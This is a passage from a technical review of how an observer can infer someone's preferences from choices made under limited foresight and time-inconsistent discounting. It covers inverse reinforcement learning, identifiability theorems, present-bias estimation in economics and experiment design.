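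A nearly correct model of behaviour does not always give nearly correct preferences. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small errors in the model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also give conditions under which the error in the rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Because the small errors were chosen adversarially, the large errors they cause may not be typical.

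A reward function that fits the observed choices can also be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies several experts who share a reward function but discount at different rates. It proves that, under one standard method, an observer who assumes the wrong rates will find either no reward function that reproduces the experts' behaviour or exactly one (up to a constant), which may be wrong. The observer notices the mistake only if no reward function fits.

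A program could learn an agent's bias from data instead of assuming one in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with neural networks in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Chan and colleagues describe the gain over assuming that choices are noisy as very limited. They say that Shah's team blamed the learned planner, which was more brittle than exact planning. For now, an explicit list of plausible biases looks like the better starting point.

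### Estimating a budget for computation

People may also differ in how much they compute before acting, and the same person may think longer about some choices than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of computation as a hidden variable. At each step, the agent draws a computation budget from its own distribution, runs a planning algorithm up to that budget and acts on the result. The observer jointly estimates this distribution and the agent's rewards.

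Many planning algorithms improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, so one run can cover every computation budget up to a chosen maximum. To find what an agent would do after 20 steps, the program has to compute what the agent would do after 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The method succeeded most clearly in mazes with five exits. Five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and the method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model and 16 per cent for a search with a fixed depth of 20. These baselines were weak, as guessing one of the four directions at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The simulated agents also followed the planning model that the observer assumed.

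Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit, though some of the errors must also reflect the agents' own random choices. Even an observer who knows exactly how far ahead an agent plans can be unsure what it prefers.

With human data, the gain in prediction nearly disappeared. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, the method identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time when it estimated budgets by players' skill, compared with 83.9 per cent for the noise model. When it estimated budgets by the difficulty of the colours, it did slightly worse than the noise model, at 82.7 against 83.5 per cent. In chess, it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for a method that varied how players explored the game tree.

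The budgets themselves made more sense. In chess, the estimated amount of search increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the colour game, the weakest pairs seemed to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about how a listener would take them. These tests support the budget as a measure of effort or skill. They give little evidence about whether it helps to discover unknown preferences, because the researchers already knew that players in both games wanted to win.

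### Foresight that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues, whose variable-depth model predicted road crossings better than a standard one, inferred rewards from human behaviour. Their method first learns a single reward function and several planners, each adding up that reward over a different number of steps. It then finds the mixture of planners that best predicts what people did in each situation. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road crossing, and ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for a highway game in which people tried to overtake every other car.

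The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes not used for fitting.

| Model | Road crossing (52 people) | Highway (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, unlimited horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

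Most of the improvement on the road crossing came from using one limited planning depth, while on the highway letting the depth vary mattered more. Direct imitation predicted behaviour best in both tasks, though on the highway a simple rule based on the time to a collision did equally well. Neither method explains what people were trying to achieve, so an observer couldn't use either to predict what people would do if the rules changed. Still, their accuracy shows that the planning model misses regularities in people's behaviour.

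The learned reward plausibly explains why people waited at the kerb. Kim and colleagues sorted the road-crossing situations into ten groups by position and how close the cars were. In all ten, the reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still, although in six people stood still more often. Under the model, people wanted to cross but waited because of what might happen next.

Allowing for limited foresight changed the inferred reward surprisingly little, and much less than it improved the predictions. The rewards from the new and standard methods had a correlation of about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Two runs of the new method correlated only slightly more strongly, at 0.80 and 0.87. Since nobody measured the participants' preferences separately, the study can't show which method's reward was closer to them.

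The evidence that inferred depth measures personality is weak. People whose depth varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the correlation weakened from −0.30 to −0.23 and lost significance after the researchers controlled for game scores. With the same control, more impulsive people increased their depth more near other cars on the highway (0.42). The correlation at the road crossing was −0.25 and not significant. Kim and colleagues interpret both results as larger versions of the average person's adjustment, which was to increase depth near cars on the highway and reduce it at the crossing. The highway measure also varied considerably between training runs.

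### Preferences set by instruction

Researchers can tell a language model what to value, which they can't do with human volunteers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave three models 23 different sets of priorities among their own payoff, a partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The models then played three games of up to five rounds. A low contribution to a common fund could mean that a model cared little about its partner, discounted later benefits or planned only one step ahead, so the researchers estimated preferences and planning together. They also allowed for noise and a habit of repeating the last action.

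The inferred priorities followed the instructions closely overall, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but there were large exceptions. For models told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it averaged 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.88 in one about a public good, but only 0.42 in one about a shared resource.

Without instructions, the models also seemed to have different preferences in different settings. They appeared to value a partner's money about as much as their own when they chose from simple menus of payoffs, but their estimated concern for the partner was close to zero in the games. An observer who inferred their preferences from the menus would have underestimated how much the models earned for themselves in the games.

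The low weight in the shared-resource game may mean that the models followed their instructions less there, or that the inference mistook a planning error for part of their values. More choices of the same kind might not show which explanation is right, since *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for some biases, observing actions alone can never distinguish a biased person from an unbiased person in different circumstances.

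## Checking what choices alone cannot identify

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with an agent that buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. Buying has a reward of −1, and exercising has a reward of −16, followed one step later by a benefit of 30. With the discount parameter k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive agent buys the membership. Once the agent is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so it goes home.

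Two other agents, with different tastes, would do exactly the same.

| Agent | Rewards for buying, exercising and the later benefit | Why it buys | Why it goes home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic, k = 1 | −1, −16, 30 | The plan seems worth 1 | Exercising seems worth −1 |
| Reward-myopic, C_g = 1 | 1, −16, 30 | It enjoys signing up | It sees only the cost of 16 |
| Optimal, no discounting | 1, −16, 10 | It enjoys signing up | Exercising would lose it 6 |

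A friend who talked her into exercising would make her better off by 14 in the first two cases and worse off by 6 in the third. Changing the situation would help an observer tell the three agents apart, but watching her for longer wouldn't, because all three would repeat the same path. If the exercise room were shut that day, the naive agent would not buy a membership, but the other two would. If the benefit came at the same moment as the exercise, the naive and reward-myopic agents would exercise, but the optimal agent would still go home. An observer who tried both changes could identify the agent, provided it was one of these three.

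### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such a list. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's skill and biases. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, and so can predict what the person would do in every state.

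Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Adding more environments doesn't help, because the observer can treat them as parts of one large environment and the same argument applies. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy a would-be helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

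Statisticians often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. They construct three absurd explanations that are close to the simplest possible. In Fred's case, the first is that he cares about nothing and smokes by rote. The second is that he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does and always takes the largest immediate reward. The third is that he gets a reward of −1 for whatever he does and always picks the worst action.

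These explanations are short because each adds only a few lines to a program for Fred's policy. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, since running an explanation's planner on its reward function also produces the policy. The proof requires a programming language in which basic operations, like finding the largest of several numbers, take little code.

Favoring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its negative. In the softmax model, reversing the sign of α and of every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, for both naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Modelers exclude the reversed version by requiring α to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but one that no record of choices could test.

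Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that any realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. I find this less convincing, because the shortest program for a person's behavior might itself contain a realistic planner and realistic goals. But the realistic explanation would then be only as simple as the absurd ones, and the observer would still have no reason to choose it.

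People manage to understand one another's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others might want and what counts as reasonable planning. An observer who considers only a few discount functions and cutoffs also makes such assumptions. The theorem shows that she can't avoid them, though hers may still be right.

### What remains unclear when the bias is known

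An observer can know someone's bias exactly and still not know what is good for her. Skalse and Abate show this by studying naive and sophisticated agents with any discount function D, along with a "resolute" agent, which follows the precommitment policy.

The naive agent values action a in state s at

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + max V₁(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and max V₁(s′) is the value of the best plan from there, with discounting that starts at a delay of 1. For the sophisticated agent, the value of its actual later behavior replaces the value of the best plan. Both then apply softmax to Q, but unlike the agents of Evans and colleagues, they don't expect their later choices to be noisy.

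Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, produce the same behavior exactly when

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Φ can be any function of the state. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between the actions available in the same state, so subtracting the same number from all of them changes nothing. For every choice of Φ, some reward function satisfies the equation. The proofs cover problems that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps.

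In the gym example, suppose the observer knows that the woman is naive, that k = 1 and α = 1, and how likely she is to make each choice. The original rewards of −1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the later benefit fit, but so do rewards of 1, −1 and 0.

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying over going home | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising over going home | −1 | −1 |
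| Probability of buying | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of exercising once inside | 27% | 27% |
| Undiscounted gain from exercising | 14 | −1 |

Her choices in the gym reveal only the sum of the reward for exercising and half of the later benefit. If the later benefit is not discounted, whether exercising is good for her depends on the reward plus the whole benefit, which her choices do not reveal.

In the general theorem, D₁ is the discount function that produced the behavior, and D₂ is another that the observer wants to use to judge or predict it. If D₁(1) and D₂(1) differ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior under D₁ but different behavior under D₂. This holds in almost any problem that is certain to end, since it requires only that the agent's actions can affect its chance of reaching some later state. The observer also can't determine the optimal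 policy for an exponential discounter unless its δ equals D₁(1). If the observed agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, D₁(1) is 0.5, so the observer can't determine the optimal policy for any other δ. Skalse and Abate prove that the ambiguity arises in some problems even when δ is 0.5.

For a reward-myopic agent with C_g of 2 or more, D₁(1) is 1, the same as without discounting. Only the weaker guarantee applies, so the ambiguity about the undiscounted optimum must arise in at least one problem that runs longer than the cutoff, but it may not arise in most of them. With C_g = 1, D₁(1) is 0 and the stronger theorem applies.

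This matters to anyone using the inferred rewards to advise the woman, because good advice would use different weights from the ones behind her choices. A gym that only wants to forecast attendance under its current arrangements can ignore it.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result and learn a planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of those tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

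Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. They used a neural network as the planner. In one version, it learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In another, it first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks. They scored the inferred rewards by having an optimal planner pursue them and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

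The table gives the results for naive hyperbolic discounters. The last column shows how often each method predicted a noiseless discounter's moves after the walls of the grid changed.

| Method | Reward earned, no noise | Reward earned, softmax noise | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 91.1% | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 87.5% | 75.8% | 61.8% |
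| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 96.1% | 47.7% | 24.9% |

The network that started without any assumption about optimality predicted moves best and learned almost nothing about the rewards. It had no reason to prefer a person who seeks R to one who avoids the opposite of R. Good predictions are therefore poor evidence that an observer has understood what someone wants. (Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which makes high accuracy hard to reach.)

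Without noise, an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality did better than either successful method of learning the bias, which fits Shah and colleagues' view that the neural network was the weak point. For the noisy discounters in their results, however, learning did far better. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that allowed for noise, but they don't report one. The scoring is also lenient, because an observer who finds the best square can score nearly the maximum while being wrong about the other six. No real person would supply 7,000 tasks in which the observer already knew what she wanted.

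### Changing the future but not the present

Economists face the same problem when they estimate β and δ from records of choices. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that for any β and δ, some set of utilities reproduces a sophisticated agent's choices exactly. To narrow down β and δ, economists need an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an action gives the same immediate utility in two situations that lead to different futures.

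For example, suppose Fred's employer announces that anyone who still smokes next month will pay more for health insurance. If today's cigarette is as enjoyable as it was before the announcement, any change in his smoking shows how much weight he gives to next month. But if the announcement also makes him feel guilty while he smokes, the economist will mistake the effect of the guilt for patience.

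A known final period helps to separate β from δ. In a three-period problem, choices in the last period reveal only utilities, because nothing follows them. In the second period, the agent's response to a change in last-period prospects reveals the weight βδ. In the first period, the agent weights the second period by βδ and the third by βδ², so its responses to changes in those periods' prospects can reveal δ and therefore β.

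This calculation also needs the agent's prediction of what it will do in the second period. If the agent is sophisticated, the economist can use what it does in that period. A naive agent's prediction is wrong and doesn't appear in the data, so the method does not readily extend to naive agents. Abbring and colleagues report that Mahajan and colleagues identified partial naivete in a three-period model, using a particular set of exclusion restrictions.

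With a longer horizon, several pairs of β and δ may fit. If the last period is T and the two restrictions apply in periods t_a and t_b, there are normally at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) such pairs. With ten periods and restrictions in the first two, the maximum is 72. Further restrictions can rule out some pairs.

Even when only one pair fits, the estimates can be very imprecise. Abbring and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each with a million agents over three periods, using β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered the product, 0.4, fairly accurately, but the separate estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4. The two parameters play nearly the same role in the equations, and only one term distinguishes them. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for direct evidence of preference reversals instead, perhaps through people's willingness to restrict their later choices.

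### Why a last-minute rush proves little

Data on when people complete a task before a deadline do not alone identify present bias. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) study a task whose payoff is drawn each day from the same distribution. Whatever the agent's β and δ, the chance that it does the task on a given day, if it hasn't already, never falls as the deadline approaches. They also prove that, for sophisticated and fully naive agents, any pattern in which this chance never falls fits essentially any β and δ, given a suitable distribution of payoffs.

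In one example, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.8, and the hassle of paying varies a little differently for each. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day.

An economist can get a single estimate of β by assuming a shape for the payoff distribution, but the estimate then depends on that shape. Heidhues and Strack simulated a time-consistent agent, whose true β is 1, with five days to do a task and uniformly distributed payoffs. They then estimated β using the correct mean, variance and δ but the wrong shape. Treating the agent as naive, they got 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic, 0.63 with a Laplace and 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. The logistic distribution gives softmax choice probabilities, so the usual softmax default can also make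 a time-consistent agent look present-biased.

Asking people each day what they would pay to be relieved of the task can help distinguish impatience from waiting for an easy day. The value of waiting falls quickly near the deadline for someone waiting for an easy day, because few chances remain, and more slowly for someone who is impatient. Even exact answers would not usefully narrow the range of β in the five-day example, but they would with 20 days if the economist also knew δ.

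### When people change their plans for good reasons

Comparing plans with later choices, as the effort experiments do, is more direct, but people may also change their plans because they have learned something. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, discuss an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which about half of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only about 20 per cent did on the day. Time-consistent people could switch in the same direction. Suppose a person has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on the day, and a 20 per cent chance of being so full that she prefers the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so she picks it, but 80 per cent of the time she will want to switch to the unhealthy one on the day.

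For choices along a single scale, where options get worse the further they are from a person's favorite, Strack and Taubinsky prove that choices rule out time consistency only if the person's ranking of some pair of options always reverses. Experimenters rarely see this. In a stylised version of the effort experiments, people plan to do half the work on the first date but do 45 per cent on average. From these data, Strack and Taubinsky get values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on how burdensome the work is and on what people learn about that and when. The value of 8.17 requires shocks that grow from the first date to the second, which seems unlikely for transcribing letters. But even if the difficulty on one date is unrelated to the difficulty on the other, the estimates run from 0.41 to 1.11.

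They also find that the commitment choices in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues do not narrow the range of possible time preferences much. Those choices are therefore weaker evidence of present bias than they first appear.

They propose measuring preferences in a unit whose value to the person stays the same, such as money paid far in the future. In the snack example, she would pay 0.2 in advance for the healthy snack. On the day, she would pay 5 for it one time in five and want 1 in compensation for taking it the rest of the time, which also averages 0.2. Her average price shows that she is consistent, although most of her choices change. Augenblick and Rabin offered wages for work on different dates and paid those wages later, so their estimate of 0.83 is more reliable in this respect than estimates based on how people divide up work.

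### Asking for predictions and offering commitment

When the woman buys her membership, the observer could ask whether she will exercise. The naive agent would say yes and the optimal agent no, while the reward-myopic agent with C_g = 1 would have no plan for the next step. The observer could also offer a free commitment to exercise. Only the optimal agent would have a reason to refuse, since the naive agent expects to exercise anyway and the reward-myopic agent doesn't consider exercising.

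Predictions help only if people report what they expect to do rather than what they hope to do. A refusal to commit is harder to interpret. In Heidhues and Strack's model, even a sophisticated present-biased agent never wants an earlier deadline, because each extra day brings another chance that the task will be easy.

### Choosing what to observe

Observing more than one situation also makes the models easier to test. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that testing them is very challenging when the researcher sees only the choices a person makes along one path, but tractable when the researcher observes several paths and uses a more general model of preferences.

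To choose situations in advance, Dubey and colleagues rank them by expected information gain, which is the experimenter's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment. If the three agents in the gym example are equally likely, the current uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Watching the original situation again would remove none of it. Shutting the exercise room would remove 0.92 bits on average, because it would distinguish the naive agent from the other two but not those two from each other. Making the benefit immediate would also remove 0.92 bits on average, and making both changes would remove all 1.58.

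Dubey and colleagues estimated this quantity for their reward trees by simulating every candidate planner in every candidate tree. A five-level tree was the most informative for inferring a planner's memory capacity along with its horizon. Smaller trees, usually with three levels, gave more information per click, which would matter if participants' time were limited. Ranking the trees by depth gave the same order as the full calculation, so the method would be more useful where the best design is less obvious.

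The calculation covers only the hypotheses the experimenter has listed. For example, a tree that is ideal for distinguishing a two-step horizon from a three-step one may provide no evidence about whether people stop searching after a large loss.

### Signs that a fitted bias is an artefact

A modeler should be suspicious of an estimated k, β or C_g in any of these cases:

- The same method finds a bias in choices simulated from an unbiased agent whose costs vary.
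- The estimate changes a lot under another plausible distribution of costs or noise.
- β and δ vary widely between random subsamples of the data, while their product barely moves.
- An unbiased agent with different utilities fits equally well, and only the modeler's prior favors the bias.
- The fitted model fails when a reward's delay changes but the reward itself does not.
- People revise their plans after learning something new, but the average price they put on each option stays the same.
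- The only evidence of naivete is that people turned down a commitment.
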